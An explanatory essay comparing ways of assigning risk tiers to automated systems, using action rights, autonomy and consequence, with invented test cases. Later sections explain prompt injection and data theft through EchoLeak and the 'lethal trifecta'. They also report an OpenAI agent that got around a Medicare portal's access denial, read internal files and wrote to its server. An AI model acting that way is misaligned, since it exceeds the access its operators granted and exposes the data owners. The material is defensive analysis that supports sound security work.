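# Risk tiers for automated systems: action rights compared with autonomy and consequence

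## What a risk tier is and what it can be based on

A risk tier is a class that an organisation or a regulator puts an automated system in. The tier determines how much testing the system must have before launch, who must approve it, and how closely people must watch it once it runs. Governments, banks and technology companies all use tiers, for ordinary software as well as for artificial intelligence (AI), and a scoring formula with a dozen fixed rules can be in a higher tier than a chatbot.

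Organisations use tiers to decide how much scrutiny each system gets, because controls take time and money and expert reviewers are scarce. A test that makes sense for software that can stop someone's benefits would be excessive for software that files newsletters. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance how an organisation will respond to a system in each one. Setting the response in advance matters because an organisation that already has a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable.

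The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems that make or support official decisions about people and businesses into four impact levels, with more oversight at higher levels. In the April 2023 text, a Level I system needs no expert review, staff training or special sign-off. Levels II and III require review by at least one qualified expert, and Level IV by at least two, as the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms. Level III also adds compulsory training courses and approval by the deputy head, the department's most senior official. At Level IV, approval must come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Systems at the lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the higher levels a human must make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen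 testing and senior accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The four levels remain in the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that assigns them.

American schemes are looser. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three bank regulators issued in April 2026, lets a bank judge a statistical model immaterial and then do little more than list and monitor it. More material models get more rigorous testing and oversight. The guidance is not binding, and a footnote excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks by taking actions), so banks have to work out their own controls for these newer systems. For federal agencies, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025)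 sets minimum safeguards for one class, "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include testing before launch, impact assessments, human oversight and a route of appeal.

All of this depends on each system being in the right tier. Under-tiering means putting a system in a lower tier than its likely harm warrants, so it runs without the checks it needs. Over-tiering is the opposite mistake, and it wastes reviewers' time on a system that could do little harm.

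In principle, a tier should follow expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Caputo and colleagues give an example where a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Nuclear power and aviation work with estimates of this kind. Most people who have to assign a tier have no such estimates, and according to the memo, some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, seem inherently hard to quantify. A practical scheme therefore sorts systems by something an assessor can look up or judge. It could use what the system has permission to do, or it could combine judgements of how independently the system's output takes effect and how much damage a wrong output would cause.

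### Action rights, autonomy and consequence

Action rights are the operations a system is technically permitted to perform, and there are three kinds. A read right lets the system retrieve data without changing it. A write right lets it create, change or delete data or settings. A send right lets it pass data or messages to someone or something outside the system. A read-only tool has only read rights, and a person or another system acts on its output. Showing an answer to the tool's own user does not count as sending, because otherwise every tool would have the send right.

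Some schemes base risk tiers on action rights because these are listed in a permissions file, and two assessors who read the same file should produce the same list. The file does not record what happens after output leaves the system, which is where bank supervisors start. The Federal Reserve guidance defines model risk by the financial damage that may come from decisions people make using a model's output, and a model can cause that damage without permission to access any account.

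Autonomy is the degree to which a system's output takes effect without a person deciding that it should. Consequence is the harm that follows if the output is wrong: how severe it is, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts and how many people it affects.

A satnav shows how action rights, autonomy and consequence can vary separately. It reads a map and the car's position but cannot turn the wheel. A driver who knows the town ignores it when the route looks wrong. In a strange city at night, the same driver takes every turn it gives with hardly any thought. The satnav has the same rights on both trips but more autonomy on the second. Consequence can change even when the satnav's rights and the driver's habits stay the same, because a ten-minute delay can matter much more to a patient in an ambulance than to a tourist. A system can also have more rights and autonomy than a satnav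 but low consequence. A sprinkler timer opens a valve every evening without anyone's approval, and an error usually does no more than leave the lawn wet.

Several frameworks for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, make some of the same distinctions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. Its example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools has low autonomy if it stops to ask its user before each step.

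That essay defines autonomy by how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, which is close to the definition above but not the same. A program that runs overnight and leaves a list for the morning shift is highly autonomous by the essay's definition, because no user was involved. By the definition used here, its autonomy depends on whether anyone on the morning shift decides what to do about the list or they simply work through it from the top.

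The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also scores permission and autonomy separately, as two of twelve dimensions. Its scale for "action authority" runs from "read-only or advisory" to full authority to execute transactions. The lowest level combines a permission (read-only) with the role an output plays in someone else's decision (advisory). If people always follow a system's advice, the lowest score for action authority would be too low, though the other eleven dimensions may make up for it.

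*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiering powerful AI models, treats consequence as a separate axis. It argues that the same capability has a different worst case in different fields, so a system for infrastructure control or aviation warrants a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose one.

### The trace from output to effect

Autonomy and consequence both depend on facts outside the software, so an assessor has to collect those facts before rating either. The assessor does this by drawing a trace, a short account of how an output turns into an effect on somebody. The trace covers what goes into the system, what comes out, who or what acts on the output, what then happens and to whom, and whether anyone could catch an error before it causes harm.

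Caputo and colleagues recommend a similar approach for advanced AI, which starts from the system's characteristics and the harms to prevent, then traces the causal path between them, including the conditions of use. The Canadian questionnaire is probably more useful to a working assessor. The Government of Canada advises departments to gather information before they start on its 65 risk questions. This information covers the decision the system will inform, how the system assists or replaces an official's judgement, who is subject to the decision, how long the effects last and whether they can be undone, the input data, and the output. A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to check the answers against the system it built.

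Under that tool's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. The answers to the risk questions add up to the impact level, so a gap in the department's knowledge can only lower the level. An assessor who hasn't found out what happens to people after the system produces its output will therefore tend to get a lower tier, which requires less of the review that might have uncovered those effects.

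### Five invented systems

The five systems below and their numbers are invented, but most large organisations run something like one of them. These systems serve from here on as test cases for each way of tiering.

| System | What it does | Rights | What becomes of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | Reads 100,000 benefit claims a year, unprompted, and gives officers a fraud score for each | Read | Officers investigate the top 2% |
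| Policy search tool | Answers staff questions from published rules | Read | The member of staff who asked reads the answer and carries on |
| Mailbox assistant | Reads mail and opens web links when asked; cannot send mail | Read | The owner of the mailbox reads the reply |
| Spam sorter | Moves mail to a junk folder, unasked | Read, write | The mail sits in the folder, where the owner can restore it for 30 days |
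| Refund agent | Pays refunds of up to $50 and messages the customer, without approval | Read, write, send | The customer has the money and the message |

The benefits scorer needs the longest trace. Its input is each incoming claim and the data the agency has attached to it, such as income, address, household, and perhaps earlier claims. Some of this data will already be wrong, because people mistype their income and clerks miskey it. The scorer outputs one number per claim. Producing that number doesn't change a claim, stop a payment, or notify anyone outside the agency. A list of permissions covers only these steps, so it would make the scorer look harmless.

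The top 2% of 100,000 claims gives officers 2,000 investigations a year, or nearly forty a week. The agency chose the percentage, and the officer decides what an investigation finds. But if the standing rule is to investigate the top 2%, the ranking determines which claimants are investigated, and no person makes that decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision, alongside assessing an application for a benefit. The effect on the claimant therefore starts when the file opens, even if the officer closes it a month later with an apology.

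What happens to the claimant depends on the agency's procedures, so the assessor has to ask about them. At the least, an investigation means letters, documents to find and probably an interview. If the agency withholds payment during the investigation, someone who claimed because they had no income can go weeks without any, and paying the arrears later does not undo a missed rent payment. The assessor should also ask whether the investigation stays on the claimant's record. If it does, and the scorer uses that record next year, one wrong score makes another more likely. The trace also includes the other 98,000 claimants. Their scores do not trigger an investigation, and the public pays for any fraud among them.

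The last question is whether anyone could catch an error in time. An officer can clear an honest claimant only by investigating them, which is too late to spare them the investigation. If half of the 2,000 files turn up nothing, a thousand people a year are investigated needlessly because of their scores. Files wrongly ranked low are harder to detect, since officers do not open low-ranked files. The agency could learn what it misses by investigating a random sample of them, and the assessor should check whether it does.

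The fixed percentage also hides faults. Suppose the agency redesigns its claim form, and one field no longer means what the scorer's formula assumes. Thousands of people then get wrong scores, but officers still receive 2,000 names, the same as last year, so the workload figures look normal. Somebody would notice only by tracking how many investigations find fraud, and only after enough of them had finished.

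A wrong output from the spam sorter hides a message, which the owner may answer late or miss, but anyone who checks the junk folder within 30 days can restore it. The spam sorter has a write right, and the benefits scorer does not. Ranking the five systems by their action rights therefore puts the scorer at the bottom, level with a tool that looks up published rules, and the refund agent, with its $50 limit, at the top. A ranking by autonomy and consequence would have to take account of the 2,000 people under investigation. If the systems should be ranked by the harm each is likely to do, autonomy and consequence seem to be the better basis.

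## Assigning a tier from read, write and send rights

Read and write rights come from computer security, where they are meant to protect data. Two 1970s models from the MITRE Corporation, a US defence contractor, cover the two main risks, which are that the wrong person sees the data or that the wrong person changes it.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) deals with secrecy on a computer shared by people with different clearances. Each program acts for a user and has a clearance and a set of "need-to-know" categories, such as the projects that user works on. Each file has a classification and its own categories. A program may access a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and it holds all of the file's categories. Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts with no forbidden access and every new access follows this rule, no program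 ever gets forbidden access, provided nobody lowers a clearance or raises a classification along the way.

A program with write rights can leak data. If it appends secret material to a file with a low classification, someone with a low clearance can read the secret there. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates the secrecy rules that prevent this. A program may read files at or below its own level and modify only files at or above it, so information moves only upward.

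Biba was mainly concerned with integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. His example is a database of transport routes between American states. Many people need to read it for routine work, but few should be able to change it, because the military's logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. One secrecy label can't express both requirements, so Biba gave programs and files a second label, an integrity level. His best-known policy reverses the secrecy rules. A program may read only data at its own integrity level or higher, and change only data at its own level or lower, which stops unreliable data from contaminating reliable data.

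Both models protect data, and neither covers the people a decision affects. The benefits scorer is authorised to read claims and changes none, so it can satisfy both models while officers investigate 2,000 people a year because of its scores. Neither model was designed to prevent that. Bell and LaPadula restricted their claims to the computer, which they called "only part of a total system". Biba defined integrity as keeping to a set code of behaviour and added that this implies nothing about the quality of the code. By his definition, a formula that puts honest claimants at the top of the list every week still has integrity, provided nobody has tampered with it.

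Biba assigned each file an integrity level based on how much its sabotage could damage national security, on a scale from confidential to top secret. Some of today's tier schemes use read and write rights without any such rating.

### From a permissions list to a tier

To assign a tier by action rights, an assessor lists every tool and credential the system has, marks the rights each one gives, rates each tool, and turns the ratings into a single tier.

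A tool is a function the system can call, such as a mailbox search. A credential is the password, key or token the tool uses to log in. The list needs both, because a tool named "look up customer" may log in with an account that can also edit customers. The assessor should mark everything the account permits, even if the tool's name suggests less or the system's instructions forbid some of it. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) gives the example of a policy that an AI system should modify only development systems, the copies that programmers test on. He calls the policy meaningless if the AI can also reach the live systems and nothing prevents it from acting there. Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes several of the schemes in use.

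The next step is to mark each line as read, write or send. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into data tools (which retrieve information), action tools (which change records or send messages) and orchestration tools (other agents that the first agent can call). An assessor can't copy these types into the list, because the action type includes both updating a customer's record and emailing the customer, which need different rights. If a system can call another agent, its list should also include whatever that agent can do. A chatbot that can call the refund agent can, in effect, pay refunds. Biba similarly treated one program's call to another as a special case of modification.

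The refund agent's list might have three lines: a lookup in the order database (read), a call to the payment system (write) and a message to the customer (send). The benefits scorer's list has one line, a lookup in the claims database (read).

OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. It suggests basing the rating on whether the tool can write or only read, whether anyone can undo its actions, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is involved. The ratings then trigger automatic safeguards, such as having the agent pause for a safety check or hand the case to a person before it uses a high-risk tool.

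OpenAI gives no weights or cut-offs, so much of the rating depends on the assessor's judgment. The refund agent's payment call has write access, needs access to a payment account, and is hard to reverse once the customer has spent the money, but each refund is at most $50. Elsewhere, the guide lists "authorizing large refunds" and "making payments" among its examples of high-risk actions. A $50 refund isn't large, but it is a payment, so an assessor could defend either a medium or a high rating.

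Read-only tools are much easier to rate, and the rating will nearly always be low, because a database query moves no money and changes nothing that anyone would need to reverse. Reversibility and financial impact are aspects of consequence, but an assessor rating a tool naturally applies them to the tool call and can easily leave out what somebody later does with the answer. The guide's first example of a good job for an agent is payment fraud analysis. An agent that did this job only by querying transactions would have only low-rated tools, even if staff froze a customer's card every time it reported something suspicious.

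OpenAI rates only individual tools, so the fourth step is up to the assessor. The simplest rule is to give the system the rating of its highest-rated tool, which makes the refund agent medium or high and the benefits scorer low. The rule doesn't account for cases where two tools can do more harm together than either could alone.

### Labels that come with the tools

Some tools have already been labelled by their developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the application the user runs, calls them. Since the March 2025 version, developers have been able to attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool.

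| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

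By default, MCP treats a tool with no annotations as one that can write, may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own environment. The Canadian questionnaire does the opposite, giving unknown answers the lowest score. MCP's approach seems safer for assigning a tier because missing information leads to more checks, but it only helps if clients apply it. The protocol's maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

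Annotations are hints and aren't guaranteed to be true. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from a server they don't trust. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to treat annotations as untrusted by default and let each client decide how much weight to give them, based on what it knows about the server. In practice, most clients trust every server the user has installed.

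An assessor can still use the labels to decide which tools to look at first, then check each tool's credentials to see what it can actually do. The Model Context Protocol maintainers similarly advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out to rely on network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software).

None of the four annotations matches the send right exactly. The closest is openWorldHint, but it also covers a web search that only brings information in. Contributors have proposed new annotations for sensitive data and outbound transfer. Even accurate use of the existing annotations would provide little protection in the case of the benefits scorer, because its developer would mark its one tool read-only and a client could then run it without asking anyone for approval.

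### AWS's four scopes

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), assigns a tier to each agent as a whole. It distinguishes agency, the range of actions a system has permission and means to take, from autonomy, how far it decides and acts without human intervention. It then defines four scopes and illustrates each with an agent that helps someone arrange a meeting.

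In Scope 1, "no agency", a person starts the agent and the agent can only read. It looks at two calendars and suggests a time, and the person books the meeting. In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent can also send the invitation, but only after the person approves. In Scope 3, "supervised agency", a person still starts the task, but the agent picks the best slot and books it without asking. In Scope 4, "full agency", the agent starts without a person's request. It notices from a meeting summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, finds a free slot and books it. Many organisations struggle to tell Scopes 2 and 3 apart, so AWS has published a test based on whether a person must approve each action before it happens, as in Scope 2, or the agent acts by itself within set boundaries, as in Scope 3.

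AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but the scopes cover neither combination. Agency and autonomy are both "none" in Scope 1, "limited" in Scope 2, "high" in Scope 3 and "full" in Scope 4.

The policy search tool and the mailbox assistant fit Scope 1, since each runs only when a person asks and neither can change anything. The refund agent fits Scope 3 if a customer's request starts each refund. The spam sorter starts by itself and moves mail without approval, as only Scope 4 agents do. However, it can only move mail to one junk folder, and AWS describes Scope 4 agents as having comprehensive access to systems. The benefits scorer doesn't fit any scope, because it is read-only, as in Scope 1, but works through 100,000 claims without anyone starting it, as in Scope 4. An assessor who had to choose would probably pick Scope 1, which has the lightest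 controls, because the agents in every other scope can change things.

AWS doesn't treat advice as an action, which is part of the difficulty. The shorter summary on its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* page allows Scope 1 systems to give information and recommendations, as long as they can't change external systems or data without a human acting. This is reasonable for a meeting time, because the person who sees the suggestion knows their own week and can pick another slot. The officers who work from the benefits scorer's list can't choose an alternative in this way.

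### Huang's score for the five systems

In December 2025, Ken Huang, who co-chairs the CSA's AI safety working group, proposed a fix in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. He objects that "no agency" is the wrong name for a system that decides which sources to search and how to combine what it finds. He also objects that AWS puts permissions and independence on a single scale. A read-only agent that runs all day by itself has different risks from an agent that can write but needs approval each time, and the four scopes do not separate the two well.

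Huang separates them with a three-by-three grid. One side is what the system can do with data: read only, write only, or both. The other side he calls agency, although it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy. Agency is low if a person is involved in most or all decisions, medium if a person oversees only the high-risk ones, and high if people review what the system did afterwards. To get a score, the assessor multiplies two numbers:

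Score = data operations (read 1, write 2, read/write 3) × agency (low 1, medium 2, high 3)

A score of 1 or 2 requires standard controls. A score of 3 or 4 requires enhanced monitoring and a mature security programme, and a score of 6 requires advanced security capabilities and approval from the organisation's leadership. A score of 9, the maximum, requires a comprehensive security programme, continuous validation and a second AI system to oversee the first.

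| System | Data operations | Agency | Score | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | Read (1) | High (3) | 3 | Enhanced monitoring |
| Policy search tool | Read (1) | Low (1) | 1 | Standard |
| Mailbox assistant | Read (1) | Low (1) | 1 | Standard |
| Spam sorter | Read/write (3) | High (3) | 9 | Comprehensive, with AI oversight |
| Refund agent | Read/write (3) | High (3) | 9 | Comprehensive, with AI oversight |

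The separate scales improve on AWS's scopes because they give the benefits scorer a place on the grid, above the policy search tool. The rest of the ranking is hard to defend. The spam sorter scores three times as high as the benefits scorer, although the spam sorter's mistakes are usually easy to undo. The spam sorter also ties with the refund agent, which pays out money, and could even outscore it. If refunds above $50 go to a member of staff, an assessor could say that a person oversees the high-risk cases, which would lower the refund agent's agency to medium and its score to 6.

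The formula doesn't count the send right either. The refund agent would get a 9 whether or not it could message customers.

A bigger gap is that the formula has no term for consequence. Suppose a shop uses the same scorer, with the same rights and independence, to rank newsletter subscribers, and staff give the top 2% a discount code. The score is still 3. Huang lists "use case factors" for organisations to consider alongside the score, including data sensitivity, regulatory requirements and the business impact of errors, but does not assign them numbers or explain how they should change the result. "Business impact" means impact on the organisation, so a claimant's missed rent payment would count only if it led to a complaint or a lawsuit.

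One of Huang's worked examples, a fraud detector, is close to the benefits scorer. It analyses millions of payments a day, starts its own investigations and sends alerts to a security team, but it can't block a payment or change an account. Huang compares it with an agent that can write but needs approval for every action, and concludes that the fraud detector is "inherently lower risk despite high autonomy" because it is read-only. But under his own formula, the fraud detector gets 1 × 3 = 3 and the agent gets 2 × 1 = 2, which puts the fraud detector in the stricter band. At least one of these rankings must be wrong, and an organisation that adopts the scheme has to decide which to follow.

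The controls Huang suggests for the fraud detector include a cap of 100,000 queries an hour, an alert if one session opens more than 50,000 customer records, and monitoring for unusual query patterns. These are sensible protections against data theft, but none measures how often the detector flags an honest customer. If the benefits scorer makes one query per claim, it takes a year to make the 100,000 queries the cap allows in an hour, so it would never come near the limit.

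Huang also recommends that new agents, whatever their final purpose, start as read-only systems under close human control for 30 to 90 days. In his sample timetable, an agent runs read-only for a year before it gains write access. This is good practice for software that will eventually make changes, because mistakes in the trial period do little harm. The benefits scorer has no such period, because its read-only trial affects claimants in the same way as full operation from the first week that officers act on its list.

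Other CSA work does take consequence into account. Reavis describes the organisation's Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment, which scores a system on how critical and autonomous it is, what it has permission to access, and how far its impact spreads. But in his own proposal for autonomy levels, he puts systems that only inform or recommend at the bottom and calls their risk "minimal because the AI has no action capability". That description fits a policy search tool and many other advice systems, but not a system whose recommendations staff must follow.

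### Stanford's tiers and the admissions screener

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* sorts AI systems into three tiers by what they can do, and also by data sensitivity, influence on decisions and exposure to outsiders. Each tier has examples and a description that begins "any of the following". Low risk includes systems that handle only low-risk data and systems that can only search, retrieve, summarise or cite. Moderate risk includes systems that inform internal decisions. High risk includes systems whose tool calls affect sensitive university data, systems that work across official records without human oversight, and systems that can take actions that are hard to reverse.

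A tool might read applications and rank them for admissions officers without being able to edit an application or email an applicant. Because it is read-only, it meets one of the conditions for Low, and one is enough. It also informs an internal decision, which makes it Moderate, and student admissions screening is the first example Stanford gives under High.

The wording doesn't settle which tier applies, so a department in a hurry could choose Low and cite the rule accurately. At Low, the department only has to complete a self-deployment checklist and have its staff familiarise themselves with best practice. At High, it must also test the tool's accuracy, monitor it regularly, provide human oversight, assess the data risk, review the system every year and keep a tested way to shut it down.

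Stanford probably meant the conditions for Low to apply together, since the tier is clearly not meant for a system that only reads but decides admissions. The easiest fix is to assign the highest matching tier, counting the examples as matches. Stanford also sorts agents by where they work, which provides a second safeguard. Its category for internal workflow agents includes tools that screen job applicants' CVs. For this category, Stanford lists risks including biased outcomes in hiring or admissions, and calls for a human to take part in reviews.

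Stanford's examples are in some ways better than its conditions. It lists spam filters under Low, although a filter that moves mail has write rights. It lists decisions about financial aid and support under High, and the benefits scorer is the closest of the five systems to these. Huang's formula reverses this order, giving the spam sorter 9 and the benefits scorer 3. Stanford's examples seem to take into account what happens to people when each system makes a mistake.

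### The case for rights

The benefits scorer is a hard case for any scheme based on rights, but organisations have good reasons to keep using such schemes. An assessor can know a system's rights before anyone uses it, because an administrator has to grant them first. Autonomy is harder to know in advance. For example, officers may question the scorer's list in the first month but work through it without question by the sixth, and nobody can predict that from a design document.

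Software can also enforce rights. Biba describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data and allows or refuses it. The monitor must cover every access and be safe from tampering, and its designers must be able to prove that it follows the policy. AWS recommends a similar approach for AI agents, which it calls a "security box". Controls outside the agent determine which tools it can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach, and no manipulation of the AI model can bypass them. For example, a payment system that refuses any refund above $50 would stop the refund agent from paying $500 even if a customer talked it into trying, whereas a limit written only in the agent's instructions might not.

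Assigning tiers by rights helps most when something goes wrong that nobody predicted. An attacker who takes over an agent can ignore its instructions and normal purpose, but has only the agent's rights unless they can gain more. The spam sorter normally moves only junk mail, but an attacker could use the same write rights to hide every message in the mailbox, so a security team has good reason to worry about it. Huang's score makes more sense as a measure of this danger than of the harm a system does while working as intended.

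Action rights are also simple to audit. To check the refund limit, an auditor can export the list of permissions, log in to a test copy of the payment system with the agent's credential and see whether a $51 payment goes through. No equally simple test exists for autonomy. Reavis lists as open questions what an audit of a system's autonomy level would look like and what evidence would show that the claimed level is the real one.

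Rights also limit direct damage, meaning damage the system does through its own operations, but the limit is often higher than it looks. The refund agent can lose only $50 at a time, but a fault that paid 10,000 wrong refunds overnight would cost $500,000. A daily limit in the payment system could cap the loss at $2,000 a day. For the spam sorter, the administrator can grant permission to move mail but not delete it, so the owner can still recover messages. Such changes are easy to make, and they limit damage even if the assessor has misjudged how the system behaves.

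No such change is available for the benefits scorer, because its only right is to read claims and it would stop working without that right. Any limit on the harm to claimants has to come from how the officers use the list.

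## When reading discloses data and harmless rights combine

The benefits scorer's rights list is accurate, but the harm comes from what officers do with the scores. Other read-only tools end up in too low a tier because their rights lists are wrong or incomplete. An assessor can correct those lists and still assign tiers by rights.

The mailbox assistant has two tools, a mail search and a link opener, and both are listed as reads. But opening a link sends a request, which includes the web address, to whoever runs the website. The address of a search engine's results page usually contains the search terms, and the search company can record them. An address could just as easily contain a sentence from the owner's mail. The link opener therefore gives the assistant an unlisted send right, even though the assistant can't send mail.

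Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three examples of how a tool can pass data out: calling an outside service, loading an image, or giving the user a link to click. The last two complicate the rule that showing an answer to the tool's own user doesn't count as sending. If the answer includes an image stored on someone else's server, the program that displays the answer may request that image without anyone clicking. The assessor has to check what the display program loads as well as what the assistant's tools can do.

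### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The flaw let an outsider extract data that Copilot could read. An attacker would have needed only a well-phrased email, according to *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025). The victim didn't have to click on anything.

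Copilot can read a lot of a company's data by design. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents among the material the EchoLeak flaw put at risk. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before the public disclosure and that customers didn't have to do anything. Nobody has found evidence that attackers used EchoLeak, so it shows only what they could have taken.

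Published severity ratings for the flaw differ on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it 9.3, or "critical", in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives it 7.5, or "high". The 7.5 reflects a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on the integrity or availability of data. Even on the lower score, a flaw that changed and deleted nothing was serious. An assessor who rates tools mainly by whether they can change things would have no reason to expect so high a score.

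Checking Copilot's permissions probably wouldn't have revealed EchoLeak either. According to TechRepublic, Copilot follows strict permission models, but EchoLeak got around them by exploiting how Copilot interpreted text. The researchers argued that an email from an outsider with few privileges should not be able to affect privileged data.

Biba's integrity policy would keep strangers' email away from a trusted program, but a mail assistant can't follow it and still do its job, because much of the mail it has to read comes from strangers. That leaves Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, which would stop private data from getting out. An assessor can apply them only after finding every way the data could leave.

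### The Medicare portal

Reading data can itself be a breach, before any of the data goes to a third party. In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One of its internal agents was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

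Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied its request, the agent found a way around the restriction.

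OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It had also written to the server, creating a small test file and reading it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records.

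The incident shows how long an unauthorized read can go unnoticed, but because the known damage was small, it is weak evidence of how much harm a read can do. Someone who finds a record altered or missing has a reason to investigate, but a file looks the same after an intruder has read it. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

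OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a read may leave a system unchanged, but a disclosure can't always be undone. A rights-based scheme can account for this by rating each read right by the data it reaches, much as Bell and LaPadula gave every file a classification. The policy search tool would keep its low rating because it reads rules that are already public. The mailbox assistant would get a higher rating because mailboxes often contain password-reset messages. Whoever obtains one may be able to take over the account it belongs to, so a right to read someone's mail can lead to write rights over their other accounts.

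The list should also record what a system can reach. For a research agent, an assessor might write "web access: read" and think only of public pages. Nobody would have listed the Medicare portal's internal files, because nobody had granted access to them. OpenAI's guide uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. An agent that can send requests to any website may reach anything a badly secured site fails to protect. A network control that allows only named sites greatly reduces that reach, and an auditor can test the control.

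### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak depended on several abilities that are ordinary on their own. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image an attacker could have created or altered.

The combination is dangerous because large language models, the AI systems behind most assistants, can't reliably tell which instructions came from their user. A model receives the user's request, the emails it has fetched and the web pages it has opened as one long sequence, so it may carry out an instruction that somebody planted in an email. This is called prompt injection. To steal data this way, an attacker has to get the model to read an instruction, collect private data and send that data out. Each step needs one of the three abilities, so removing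 any one of them stops the theft.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack had worked since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. They can't do that for customers who combine tools from different sources themselves. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways.

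The mailbox assistant has all three abilities. Its mail search reaches private data and brings in untrusted content, since anyone who knows the owner's address can email them. Its link opener brings in untrusted content from web pages and can communicate externally. The assistant is only supposed to open links when its owner asks, but if that limit exists only in its instructions, a request planted in an email or web page might get past it.

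Suppose an assessor rates each tool separately and gives the assistant the higher of the two ratings. The mail search gets a low rating because it can't send anything anywhere, and the link opener gets one because it can't reach the mailbox, so the assistant is rated low too. Yet an attacker could use the two together to steal mail. Taking the highest rating works when one tool can do the damage alone, but this attack needs both tools and would fail if the administrator removed either one.

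The same link opener would be far less worrying in the policy search tool, which has no private data to steal. Model Context Protocol maintainers similarly say that the safety of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. They treat risk as a property of the session, because users often combine tools from several servers in one session.

The assessor can do better with little extra work by marking each tool for the three abilities, pooling the marks for every tool available in the same session, and checking whether all three are present. Ten tools need thirty marks, whereas testing every pair would take forty-five tests and could still miss an attack that needs three tools. This method also identifies a single tool that has all three abilities, such as Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish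 what it had read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers anything that alters data or settings. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

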